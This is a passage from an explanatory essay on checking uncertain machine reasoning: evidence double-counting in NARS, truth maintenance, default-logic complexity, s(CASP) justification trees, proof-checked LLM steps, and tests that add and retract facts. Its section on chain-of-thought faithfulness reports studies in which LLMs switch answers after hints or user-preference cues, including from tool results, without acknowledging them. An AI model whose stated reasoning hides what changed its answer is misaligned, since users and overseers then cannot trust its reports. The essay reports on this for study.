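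How many generations an identifier survives depends on the size limit of the base. Docs.rs' *narust-158 0.3.1*, the published code of a reimplementation of OpenNARS in the programming language Rust, includes a test that merges the base {4} with {1, 3, 2} under a limit of three. The result is {1, 4, 3}, without identifier 2.

Suppose each of those four reports is worth nine observations and the merged belief correctly has 36, for a confidence of 0.973. Report 2 is still in memory with the base {2}, which doesn't overlap with the merged belief's base, {1, 4, 3}. Revision can therefore add report 2 again, giving 45 observations and a confidence of 0.978. By the same merging rule, the new base is {1, 2, 4}, which omits report 3, so that report could also be counted again. Repeated evidence can thus still raise confidence, though more slowly, even though evidential bases were meant to prevent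 this.

The Rust code merges two lists by taking identifiers from each in turn, which pushes an identifier back to at most twice its previous position. A limit of 8 therefore guarantees that an identifier stays in the list through three merges, and each doubling of the limit guarantees one more. Hahm's *NARS Python* sets the limit at 30, while the configuration of a Prolog version published by SWI-Prolog sets it at 20,000. Two programs that implement the same logic may thus report different confidence values after a long run on the same input.

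Inflating a belief's confidence in this way can also lead NARS to choose the wrong belief later, because it chooses between overlapping beliefs by their confidence. For example, it would choose a belief based on nine observations, each counted twice (confidence 0.947), over one based on fifteen observations, each counted once (0.938).

### Separate identifiers, one source

Even a base of unlimited length would not reveal that the same report had been entered twice. Under Wang's definition, each occurrence of a judgment in the input gets its own base, and the identifiers don't record where the judgment came from. If a user pastes in the birdwatcher's report twice, the two copies get different identifiers, so the system counts them as separate evidence and the confidence still rises to 0.947.

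The system can't avoid counting the same evidence twice just by rejecting sentences it has seen before, because two birdwatchers at different lakes may send in the same sentence, and the second report is then new evidence. Reports that differ may also not be independent. Three newspapers may rewrite one agency's story, and two cameras may share a faulty lens design. To detect this, the system would need to know who copied whom or who made the lens, and the input usually doesn't include that information.

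Combining reports is harder when they come through the same messenger. Suppose Bob and Carol have each watched swans, but both of their reports reach you through Alice, whom you only half trust. Subjective logic, another system that attaches amounts of evidence to statements, has an operation for discounting a report by your trust in its messenger. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) shows that if you discount each report with this standard operation and then combine them, you count the evidence about Alice twice. The paper replaces the operation with a rule that only scales the evidence Alice passes on, so evidence about her is no longer mixed into the evidence about swans. If your trust in her amounts to a factor of 0.5, Bob's ten observations become five and Carol's six become three. The total is eight, the same as if you had combined all sixteen observations first and then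 halved them.

NAL would not pool two conclusions about swans if it derived both from the same belief about Alice's reliability, because both would carry that belief's identifier. This is safe, but it wastes either Bob's observations or Carol's. The scaling rule keeps both and is correct as bookkeeping, but it doesn't make the two reports independent. If Alice invented both reports, both are false, and adding eight observations treats that shared risk like two separate risks.

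### Records of what depends on what

Wang compares the evidential base to a truth maintenance system, a kind of program Jon Doyle described in 1979 that works alongside a reasoner and stores a justification for each conclusion. Each justification lists the beliefs that must be currently accepted, and those that must not be, for it to support the conclusion. A justification for "Tweety flies" might require that "Tweety is a bird" is accepted and "Tweety is a penguin" is not.

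When someone adds that Tweety is a penguin, the program withdraws "Tweety flies". It then follows the stored links and withdraws any belief that depended on it, such as "the cage needs a lid", unless that belief has another valid justification. When it finds a contradiction, it follows the links backwards to find an assumption to give up. It also doesn't let beliefs support one another in a circle, a rule equivalent to the ban on double counting.

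Johan de Kleer's version, published in 1986, stores for each conclusion the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. Suppose "the cage needs a lid" follows from assumptions A and B together, and also from A and C together. The program labels it {A, B} or {A, C}. A reader can see from the label that there are two arguments for the lid, that the conclusion still follows if either B or C alone is dropped, and that both arguments depend on A.

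In NARS, a belief that pools two such arguments could at most carry the flat list {A, B, C}. The list would be the same whether all three assumptions were necessary or any one were sufficient. It is therefore good for detecting overlap but nearly useless for working out what would happen if A were false.

The richer label can become very large, since 30 assumptions have over a billion possible combinations. De Kleer's program keeps only the smallest sufficient sets and discards combinations known to be contradictory, which helps in many problems but doesn't remove the worst case. Neither program weighs evidence, so they don't replace the numbers in NARS. Both record only the dependencies the reasoner passes to them. If two newspapers copied the same story and nobody has entered that fact, their reports appear as separate assumptions.

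### Searching for an exception

Missing evidence is harder to check for than evidence that was used or repeated, because it isn't in the record. It matters in default logic because a reasoner can conclude that Tweety flies only after establishing that nothing it accepts implies otherwise. If its memory contained the sentence "Tweety doesn't fly", it could look that up. More often the exception follows only from several facts together, for example that Tweety came from the north enclosure, that the north enclosure holds only birds from a certain shipment, and that the shipment was all penguins.

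In propositional logic, which deals with whole statements and has no "all" or "some", this search always ends, but it may take far too long. Deciding whether a set of propositional statements is consistent is a typical NP problem. A proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. In 1992, Georg Gottlob showed that reasoning with defaults is harder still, on the usual assumptions of complexity theory:

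| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is there any extension at all? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is the conclusion in at least one extension? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is the conclusion in every extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

"Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems with one search inside another. The reasoner has to find the right combination of defaults to apply, and with 40 defaults there are over a trillion combinations. Checking each one requires solving consistency problems that are themselves hard. Even if an oracle solved these instantly, the outer search would remain. Π₂ᵖ contains the complements of the problems in Σ₂ᵖ. A sceptical reasoner has to rule out every combination that would produce an extension without the conclusion.

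If all the defaults are simple ones like the two about Nixon, in which the consistency condition is the same as the conclusion, at least one extension always exists. The other two questions stay as hard as before. These results concern the worst case, so an engine may answer quickly on the defaults that a particular hospital or insurer uses. However, fast answers on past cases don't guarantee fast answers on new ones.

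The problem is harder in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from given premises. If a statement does follow, a program that lists proofs one after another will eventually find a proof of it. If it doesn't, the program may run forever, and no program can recognize every statement that doesn't follow.

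To apply the default "birds fly" to Tweety, a reasoner must confirm that no proof of "Tweety doesn't fly" exists, and no method can confirm this in every case. After an hour without finding a proof, the reasoner can't always tell whether there is none or whether the shortest one would take two hours to find. An engine with a deadline must therefore either use a weaker language or draw conclusions before it has finished looking for exceptions.

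### OSCAR's promise

Pollock took the second approach in OSCAR, a program he developed at the University of Arizona. OSCAR draws a defeasible conclusion, then looks for rebutting and undercutting defeaters. It stores its arguments in a network of support and defeat links, and when it finds a new argument, it recomputes which conclusions stand.

Pollock separates two standards for a conclusion. It is justified if it survives all the arguments found so far, and warranted if it would survive all the reasoning the reasoner could ever do from its present information. A conclusion can lose its justification and regain it as reasoning continues. Suppose OSCAR infers at step 10 that Tweety flies, finds an argument at step 1,000 that Tweety is a penguin, and discovers at step 50,000 that the penguin report was a joke. The conclusion that Tweety flies is justified, then unjustified, then justified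 again. It was warranted the whole time if no further argument overturns it.

Since no program can simply compute the warranted conclusions in first-order logic, Pollock asked for something weaker. Write J(n) for the set of conclusions justified after n steps. The criterion is that for every claim P the reasoner is interested in,

- if P is warranted, there is some step N after which P always stays in J(n);
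- if P isn't warranted, there is some step N after which P always stays out of J(n).

Pollock argued that OSCAR meets this criterion, provided the rules someone gives it satisfy certain conditions. A user can interrupt it at any moment and get the conclusions justified so far, and given unlimited time it will settle on the right answer to each question. That is a real achievement for an engine whose conclusions can never be final.

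The criterion doesn't specify N, which can be different for each claim. Someone who reads "Tweety flies" at step 500 sees the same output as someone who reads it at step 60,000, although only the first answer is about to be withdrawn. No program can supply N in general. If one could, a user could run it for N steps and read off whether the claim was warranted, but Church and Turing showed that a decision procedure of this kind is impossible.

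The right answer here also depends on the information OSCAR started with. Without the information that the penguin report was a joke, OSCAR would have reached the other answer and kept it, and it would still have met Pollock's criterion.

### What NARS reads and what it forgets

NARS offers no comparable guarantee. OSCAR's criterion assumes unlimited time and enough memory to keep every argument that might matter. NARS is designed to work with neither, so it must discard information as it runs, and an exception it could have found may be gone before it checks for one.

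In Wang's design, memory consists of concepts, each named by a term such as "bird" and containing the sentences about that term. The system repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick a concept.
2. Pick a task from it, which is a sentence to work on.
3. Pick a belief from the same concept.
4. Apply every inference rule that fits the pair.
5. Return the three items with adjusted priorities, and store the new conclusions.

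The system picks each item at random, with a probability proportional to the item's priority, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a concept holds ten beliefs. Nine have a priority of 0.9, and the tenth, a report that Tweety is a penguin, has a priority of 0.1. The report's chance of being picked in each draw is 0.1/8.2, or 1.2%. If the priorities stayed fixed, the chance that the system still hadn't picked the report would be 29% after 100 draws and about 0.2% after 500.

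But priorities decay with time and rise when an item fits the current context or helps to answer a question. The system also uses them to choose what to throw away when space runs out. *A General Theory of Intelligence* adds that a task can receive more resources when the system derives it repeatedly. Repetition can therefore affect an answer even if evidential bases work perfectly. If many inputs lead to the same claim, the system may spend more time on it and less on the one report that contradicts it.

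OpenNARS selects items probabilistically, so a low-priority item always has some chance of selection. ONA instead processes the highest-priority events first, and when its queue is full, a new event displaces the lowest-priority one. A low-priority item must wait until the priority of those above it has decayed, and it may be removed before then. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, reports that only a minority of statements can be selected in a given period and that most are removed.

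Two of ONA's formulas deserve a checker's attention. The priority of a new conclusion is a product of several factors, one of which is its truth expectation,

e = c·(f − 1/2) + 1/2

A robin supports "animals are birds" at (1, 0.45), which gives an expectation of 0.725. A tiger counts against it at (0, 0.45), which gives 0.275. Other things being equal, the derived counterexample therefore gets a little over a third of the priority of the derived confirmation, though it carries just as much evidence. This bias makes sense in a system meant mainly to find out what is the case, but it is awkward in a system that relies on later evidence to correct hasty generalizations.

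The other formula governs long-term memory, where ONA discards the concepts with the lowest usefulness. Usefulness increases with the number of uses divided by (time since last use + 1). Before a final rescaling that keeps the order, a concept used 50 times, most recently 999 steps ago, scores 50/1,000 = 0.05, while one used once, just now, scores 1. ONA therefore discards the first concept before the second, and if the first held the only information about a rare exception, ONA loses that information too.

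In Wang's design, a derived task has no explicit link to its parent, so it can remain after the system has forgotten the parent. A NARS may also keep a belief after forgetting the sentences it came from, with only their identifiers left in the belief's base. Doyle's program, by contrast, withdraws conclusions when their support disappears.

The answer can therefore depend on timing and order. If the penguin report arrives while the system is busy, its priority may decay before the system considers it with the question about Tweety. If it arrives just after the question, its priority is still high, so the system is more likely to consider the two together. The order of inference steps also affects confidence, as the migrating robins showed. Wang accepts that the circumstances of a task become unrepeatable in a complicated enough system, although a NARS that starts from an empty memory and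 receives exactly the same input for its whole life is repeatable in principle.

His team also regards the control part of NARS as unfinished, and *Memory and Control* calls it "less mature" than the logic. According to the technical report *PAGI TR 11*, the logic determines what the system can derive, while the control mechanism determines which of those conclusions it actually derives. Checking every rule in NAL on paper therefore leaves the control mechanism unchecked.

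Published results don't fill this gap. Hammer and Lofthouse had ONA answer questions about drawn shapes, such as which shape was to the left of an unfilled circle. Given 20 inputs, it answered correctly 80% of the time within 50 inference steps. This figure is useful to someone working with the same shapes and step limit, but it doesn't show how many of the failed answers would have been correct with 500 steps or with the inputs in another order.

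### Running it again

A user can find out by running the system more than once and changing one thing at a time:

1. Reset the memory, load the same inputs and save the original result, including the frequency, confidence, evidential base and time taken. If the program makes random choices, save the seed, the number that fixes them, or repeat each run several times.
2. Shuffle the inputs.
3. Increase the time budget, for example to two, four and ten times the original.
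4. Remove one source at a time, with everything that came from it.
5. List the conclusions that changed, and look at the inputs responsible.

The reset matters most in the fourth step, because deleting a report from a running NARS may leave beliefs derived from it in memory. A memory preloaded from an earlier run can also contain such beliefs.

Shuffling also needs care because the order of some inputs is part of their content. When ONA receives "the light comes on" followed by "the bell rings", it treats this as evidence that the first event leads to the second, and the evidence weakens as the gap between them grows, so shuffling the events changes the facts ONA is given. General statements, like those in a reference book, are safe to shuffle.

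Ten inputs can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders, so a tester has to sample them. If 20 random orders all give the same answer, up to about 14% of all orders could still give a different answer, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 matching runs.

Here is a small constructed case. A traveller wants to know whether the island ferry runs this Sunday. Four reports are available, each worth nine observations:

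- Report 1, the printed timetable: it runs.
- Report 2, the local newspaper: it runs.
- Report 3, a guidebook website: it runs.
- Report 4, a notice on the quay: it doesn't run.

The engine pools reports as NARS does, but it reads them in order of arrival and has time to read only three. The traveller will go to the quay if the frequency is above 0.6.

| Run | Reports read | Frequency | Confidence |
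|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.964 |
| Notice first | 4, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.964 |
| Time for all four | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.973 |
| Time for all four, timetable removed | 2, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.964 |
| Time for all four, notice removed | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.964 |

The original result looks unanimous only because the engine ran out of time before reaching the notice. Shuffling the evidence reveals this because the notice comes last in only a quarter of the possible orders. The larger budget reveals it too. The removal runs use the larger budget because under the original one, removing the timetable would also make room for the notice, and the traveller couldn't tell which change had altered the frequency.

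The frequency varies a lot between rows, but the advice is always the same. Removing the newspaper or the website instead of the timetable also gives 0.67. The traveller might reasonably conclude that the answer is robust and act on it.

Now suppose that the newspaper and the website both copied their times from the timetable, which the ferry company printed before it scheduled repairs. The four reports then come from only two sources, which disagree. Pooling one report for and one against gives a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.947, which is below the traveller's threshold. Removing one report at a time could not reveal this, because two of the three matching reports would always remain. Removing all three together drops the frequency to 0. The traveller should therefore also remove sources that might share an origin as a group, but has to suspect the connection first. Testing every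 pair instead takes 435 runs for 30 sources, and would still miss a group of three.

An answer that stays the same when the system is given two, four and ten times its original time budget may still change at eleven, for the same reason that OSCAR couldn't announce N. If NARS changes its answer after a longer run, the new answer isn't necessarily better, because the system has had more time to forget as well as to reason.

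Every run in the table also uses the same rules, the same translation of the notice and the same four reports. If the formal version of the notice had "Saturday" in it by mistake, processing it in a different order would not correct the mistake. If the harbour master had never put up a notice, every order, budget and single removal would give a frequency of 1 even though the ferry was in dry dock, and only a run with a new fact added could change that answer.

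## Checking the recorded steps

Rerunning the ferry question shows whether the advice changes, but not how the engine got from the reports to the answer. To see that, the traveller needs a record of the steps, and the record's value depends on how it was produced. A symbolic engine can save the derivation it used to compute the answer. An LLM can write its steps in a fixed format that software can check, even if the LLM reached its answer another way. More often, an LLM writes free text, which may read well but leave out what decided the answer.

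### Derivations in s(CASP)

s(CASP) is an engine for answer set programming, a kind of rule language in which "not" means "there is no evidence that". Its solutions, called stable models, play the part that extensions play in default logic. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, give two rules for the familiar birds:

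```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) :- penguin(X).
```

In words, X flies if X is a bird and there is no evidence that X is abnormal. X is abnormal if X is a penguin.

Most engines for such rules compute whole stable models, which settle every question at once. s(CASP) is goal-directed, meaning that it starts from one question and works backward through the rules until it reaches facts. If the only fact is that Tweety is a bird, and you ask whether Tweety flies, the justification tree in plain English is

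- Tweety flies, because
  - Tweety is a bird, and
  - there is no evidence that Tweety is abnormal, because
    - there is no evidence that Tweety is a penguin.

This tree is the path by which the search succeeded, so the explanation matches the computation. To prove the lines about missing evidence, s(CASP) first derives a second set of rules from the original ones to define when each conclusion fails. If you add that Tweety is a penguin, the query fails, and the engine can return a tree showing that there is no evidence that Tweety flies because Tweety is a penguin and therefore abnormal.

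Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, tested the trees on a program that encodes about 80 pages of rules for treating chronic heart failure. For one patient, the program chose ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drugs. The tree lists three reasons: the stage of the disease, a measurement of how well the heart pumps, and no evidence of danger in taking the drug. Under the third reason, it lists no evidence of a history of angioedema (a dangerous swelling) and no evidence of pregnancy. A doctor who reads this knows what to ask the patient. Producing the tree added at most 15% to a running time of about a third of a second.

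The doctor does need to ask, because "no evidence" may only mean that nobody entered the patient's history. The wording of an explanation can hide this. Arias and colleagues let programmers replace the stock phrases with friendlier ones, and in one of their examples "there is no evidence that" Bob is at home becomes "Bob does not stay at home". The derivation is the same, but it doesn't support the stronger wording.

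The same example has a more serious problem. Bob goes to the opera on any day when there is no evidence that he is at home. He is at home on any day when there is no evidence that he goes to the opera, and he is always at home on Mondays. Asked when Bob goes to the opera, s(CASP) answers that it can be any day except Monday. In the tree for Tuesday, Bob goes to the opera because there is no evidence that he is at home, and there is no such evidence because we assume that he goes to the opera. The rules equally support Bob being at home on Tuesday, and a user who asked about that would get an equally valid tree. As in the Nixon example, there are two extensions, and the tree for one doesn't show the other.

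A tree also gives only one sufficient reason for each line. In an eye-clinic example, the rules exclude laser surgery for Peter both because he is short of money and because he is due for corrective lenses, but the tree includes only the first reason. De Kleer's labels, which list every minimal sufficient set of assumptions, are more useful for working out what would happen if Peter inherited money.

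### Steps an LLM writes and an engine checks

An LLM has no derivation of this kind to save, so Li and colleagues train it to write one. In their framework, Proof-Carrying Reasoning with LLMs (PCRLLM), the LLM reads a problem in English and answers in a structured format. For each step it writes two premises, a conclusion and the NAL rule that connects them. Every statement comes with a frequency, a confidence and an evidential base, which is the list of inputs the statement is based on. A NAL engine then takes the premises as written, derives every conclusion NAL allows from them, and compares the closest one with the LLM's conclusion.

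Each problem takes two steps to solve. A generator picks one of nine ways in which two premises can share a term, draws a conclusion from them, and combines that conclusion with a third premise to reach the final one. It uses made-up terms such as "ID_3939", so the LLM can't answer from prior knowledge. It also adds two irrelevant premises as distractors. It then puts the premises into English, choosing from 20 phrasings for each kind of relation and turning each frequency into words like "usually true". The English leaves out the confidence, which defaults to 0.9, and the prompt doesn't indicate which premises belong together.

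A conclusion can earn 75 points. The subject, the predicate, the relation between them, the rule and the evidential base are worth 5 points each, all or nothing. The frequency and confidence are worth 25 each, in full if they are within 0.05 of the engine's value and not at all if they are off by 0.2 or more. For a difference d in between, the score is

25 × (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − (d − 0.05)/0.15))²

Suppose the premises are "A is a B" and "B is a C", both at (1, 0.9). Deduction gives "A is a C" at (1, 0.81). These are the grades for some possible mistakes:

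| Mistake in the conclusion | Points out of 75 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 1.00 |
| Wrong subject ("D is a C") | 70 | 0.93 |
| Wrong rule named | 70 | 0.93 |
| Confidence copied from the premises (0.9) | 64.4 | 0.86 |
| Frequency off by 0.2 or more | 50 | 0.67 |

A conclusion about the wrong thing therefore scores higher than the right conclusion with slightly too high a confidence. Partial credit makes sense for training because it rewards a model for getting closer to the right answer, and Li and colleagues chose parts of the scheme for that purpose. Anyone who relies on the steps should require every field to match.

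The scorer also compares the conclusion of the first step with the premises of the next, to check whether the steps connect. Multiplying the result by the grades for the steps gives a measure of formal conformity, which can be computed without an answer key. In testing, Li and colleagues also multiply this measure by a grade for the final answer.

They tested small versions of Qwen 2.5, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For each size they trained three copies, each on 100 examples covering a different third of the nine patterns, and tested all three on 100 problems covering every pattern. Taking the best of the three answers raised scores, and pairing the opening step from one copy with the final step from another raised them further, though less for the largest model. The larger models made more formatting errors, such as a missing bracket, which a separate LLM had to repair. Scores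 rose with size, but in many settings fewer than a fifth of the answers passed even fairly loose thresholds.

These results show that very small models with very little training struggled to imitate NAL, and they can't be extended to the much larger models now in use. The checking method and its main gap, however, don't depend on the model. Li and colleagues can't trace each premise back to a sentence in the problem, so the LLM can still invent a premise. If the problem says that robins are birds and the LLM writes that robins are fish, it can then conclude that robins have gills, and the engine will accept the step. An answer key would probably expose the error in a test, but a user with a new question doesn't have one. Li and colleagues leave it to the user to accept or reject each premise, which they admit is inconvenient.

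### Proofs tied to a data source

One way to stop an LLM inventing premises is to let them come only from a source it can't write to. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, does this for questions about tables, using the proof language Lean. The system, called EG-VAR, works as follows:

1. An LLM turns the question into a formal goal with a gap where the answer belongs.
2. It calls tools that look up or add up cells in the table. The surrounding software records each result as a fact, and the LLM has no means of creating such a fact itself.
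3. Rules called lifts connect the contents of cells to statements about the world, for example from "this cell contains Alabama" to a statement about the state of Alabama. Someone prepares and audits these for each table in advance.
4. The LLM proposes an answer and a proof. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it.

If the kernel accepts the proof, the system labels the answer "verified". If the LLM runs out of attempts, the system gives no answer. Ren proves that, under stated assumptions about the software, every observation behind a verified answer came from a recorded tool call, and every step follows by Lean's rules from those observations and the declared lifts and axioms. Anyone can recheck the proof without running the LLM.

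EG-VAR correctly answered 120 of 120 unambiguous questions from a public set. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model EG-VAR used, got 114 right with the same tools but no proofs, and 107 with only the table. In this test EG-VAR also received a correct formal goal for each question, so it skipped the translation step, which causes much trouble elsewhere.

Ren then changed some of the numbers in the tables so that they contradicted what a model would remember. Some changes were huge, such as cutting Italy's GDP to $50, and others were small. The table below gives the number of answers, out of 20, that followed the altered table:

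| | Sonnet 4.6, huge changes | Sonnet 4.6, small changes | Haiku 4.5, huge changes | Haiku 4.5, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 16 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Same tools, no proofs | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The proofs made a difference of two to four answers for Sonnet and none for Haiku, the weaker model, which already followed the table whenever it had tools. With 20 questions per column, this is modest evidence that the proofs improve accuracy. A stronger reason to use them is that users can see which answers have a proof.

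But these answers also show that a "verified" claim can be false. One altered table listed Mont Blanc at 4,500 metres and Monte Rosa at 4,634. A system that follows the table will verify the false claim that Monte Rosa is the higher mountain.

When LLMs also had to write the formal goals, Sonnet misstated the question in 4 of the 120 cases and Claude Opus in 2. The kernel can't detect this, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid. Ren also accepts that EG-VAR can certify a false claim when a lift is wrong. For example, if a lift treats a column of infection counts by state as infection rates, EG-VAR could prove that the most populous state has the highest rate. The same lift would make the answer to every later question about that column unreliable.

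### What a valid step leaves open

A valid step shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises by the stated rule. If an LLM wrote out the earlier deduction that penguins fly because they are birds, a NAL engine would accept the step, although neither system had checked whether penguins might be an exception. The engine would also accept "animals are birds", inferred by induction from the robin, which is a legal step in NAL but one that nobody who knew any other animals would choose to take. The checker does not test whether a rule suits the case. Proof languages have the same limitation, since a proof stays valid whether or not its axioms describe anything real.

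s(CASP) does somewhat better on exceptions, because a default like the one about birds contains the condition "not abnormal" and the tree has to include a line for it. A reader can see that the engine looked for penguins. If nobody wrote a rule about injured birds, however, the tree has no line about injuries, and a reader has to think of them unprompted.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record format with separate fields for the unstated assumption that links the evidence to the claim, for defeaters and for missing evidence. An AI agent must fill in a record before it stores a memory or approves a plan. In the paper's flood-rescue example, a predictive model predicts with high confidence that a plan will succeed, but its diagnostic scores show that the situation is unlike those it learned from. The record puts the plan on hold and requires a drone observation, after which the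 agent switches to another route.

The rescue example is invented, and Chang and Chang report no experiments. They also state that their scores measure compliance with a declared policy, not the quality of the reasoning. A field for defeaters would at least prompt someone to look for one. But like "no evidence of angioedema", an empty field could still mean either that the agent searched thoroughly or that it hardly searched.

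### Whether free text reports what changed the answer

Reasoning LLMs write a passage of working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A reader can assess it like any other argument. If the premises are true and the steps hold, it supports the answer however the LLM actually reached it. But few users check every step of a long text, and some want to know things that checking can't reveal, such as whether the LLM just agreed with an opinion in the question. They need the text to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually influenced the answer.

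Nobody can look up what influenced an LLM's answer, so researchers plant an influence and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of this test. The researchers take open-ended questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Because the model was right before the hint and has no short list of options to guess from, it is unlikely to give the hinted answer by accident. Another LLM judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence, and the score is the share of the kept cases in which it does. If the model switches on 40 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 30 of those 40, it scores 75%.

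Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this kind of test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before, and an answer key obtained without permission. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged the answer key most often (79.4%), and the professor's opinion (53.9%) and their own supposed earlier choice (35.5%) much less often.

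In an often-quoted 2025 result, Chen and colleagues reported far lower figures of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't mean the model became more honest. He points out that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the provider may have updated the model.

The choice of judge matters within Young's study too. His main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which accepted certain key phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of LLMs, gave 82.6% overall. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the second method gave 97.3% and the main judge 53.9%, presumably because models often mention the professor without admitting that they follow him. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the second method and seventh under the main judge. Young had no human labels to show which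 method was more accurate, so the ranking of models deserves less weight than the finding that all of them leave out some influences.

Young searched for key words and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, distinguishes such word matches from faithfulness, but the gap is large enough that a user who sees only the final answer should not expect to learn about the hint.

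All these hints point to a wrong answer, and models may treat helpful information differently. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports from earlier work that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, as with a calculation too long to do in one go. On easier questions, a model may settle on its answer early and then keep writing. The same paper notes that most tests judge a response as a whole, so they don't show which steps mattered.

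An agent also picks up information from emails, files and search results, where nobody has labelled it as a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received information about the user's leanings, for example that the user was conservative. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either summarised plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material, such as a string of emails.

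Among the answers that took the user's side, Gema and colleagues measured the share whose chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than looking for a mention. On every model, this share was lower when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user, and lower for raw material than for a summary. The drop from user to tool ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B, but OLMo rarely followed preferences that came from a tool, so few of its answers were affected. Among all answers, the share that followed the preference without recording the decision was 3 to 21 points higher when the information came from a tool.

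Some of these answers may have matched the user's side by coincidence, in which case there was no decision to record. The researchers reduced but did not eliminate this risk by including only questions on which the model had been noncommittal without the information. A second LLM judge found more recorded decisions for every model, but the main pattern held.

Asking the models to be more open didn't reliably help. Telling them to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between user and tool on seven models and widened it on four. On the Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became less open in their chain of thought about preferences in the user's message.

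Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts of eight of the models and score how far each answer was tailored. It scored an answer that followed the preference higher than one that didn't about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of this accuracy came from the question, the background information and the answer. Adding the chain of thought raised the figure by one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and had no detectable effect when the preference came from a tool.

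## Testing how conclusions change with new information

A chain of thought may leave out what decided the answer, but a user can learn something about what did by changing the information and seeing how the answer changes. The reruns of the ferry question mostly reordered or removed reports the traveller already had. A tester can also add new facts whose effect on the conclusion is known beforehand.

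### The add-and-remove test

The tester starts with one conclusion that the engine has drawn from a default. The tester then adds three facts in turn, each to the original information alone: one that should defeat the conclusion, one that should strengthen it, and one that should make no difference. Finally, the tester adds the defeating fact again and retracts it, so that the engine has only the information it started with.

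Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, borrow an example from a list of test problems that Lifschitz published in the 1980s. Heavy blocks are normally on the table, and block A is heavy. Is block A on the table? With some further facts added, the example covers the whole test:

| Added fact | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Jack saw block A on the table | Yes, with more support |
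| Block A is red | Yes, with the same support |
| Mary, who is reliable, saw block A on the floor | No |
| Block A is an exception to the rule | Can't tell |
| Block A is an exception, then a correction: it isn't | Yes, as at the start |

Mary's report is a rebutting defeater and the exception is an undercutting one, so they need different answers. The irrelevant fact should look relevant. Most engines will ignore the colour of a block, but "block B is an exception to the rule" is a harder test because it sounds like a defeater but is about the wrong block.

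An engine that answers "yes" to everything gets four of the six rows right. A tester should therefore count the example as passed only if every row is right, or at least report the rows separately.

In NARS, a tester can calculate the expected answers in advance. Suppose "heavy blocks are on the table" is at (0.9, 0.9) and "block A is a heavy block" is at (1, 0.9). Deduction then puts block A on the table at (0.9, 0.729), the same values as for the flying penguins. Adding Jack's report at (1, 0.9) should change this to about (0.98, 0.92), while adding Mary's instead, at (0, 0.9), should change it to about (0.21, 0.92). The exception is harder to handle because it isn't evidence about where the block is. Revision therefore has nothing to pool, and the programmer has to build the exception into the rule about heavy blocks.

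Retracting a fact is also difficult. Suppose Mary admits that she was looking at another block. If the tester enters the opposite of her report at (1, 0.9), NARS pools all the evidence and gets about (0.55, 0.95), because her nine mistaken observations still count. To restore (0.9, 0.729), the tester has to reset the memory and reload it without her report.

With an LLM, the tester can start a new conversation without the defeater, but this only checks whether the model answers the same question the same way twice. Correcting the fact within the same conversation is more realistic because the mistaken sentence and the model's reply to it remain in the text the model works from, as they would for a user who had just noticed an error.

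### Holding on to an earlier answer

The program DERELAB generates conversations of this kind. It builds a graph of defaults and exceptions and turns the graph into English one sentence at a time. After each sentence, it prompts the model to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether a conclusion holds. Some graphs are chains of defaults, and others are class hierarchies like the one with the royal elephants. The names are invented words such as "Kitylu", so the model can't use what it learned about penguins in training. A second program, the resolver, computes the correct answer from the part of the graph revealed so far.

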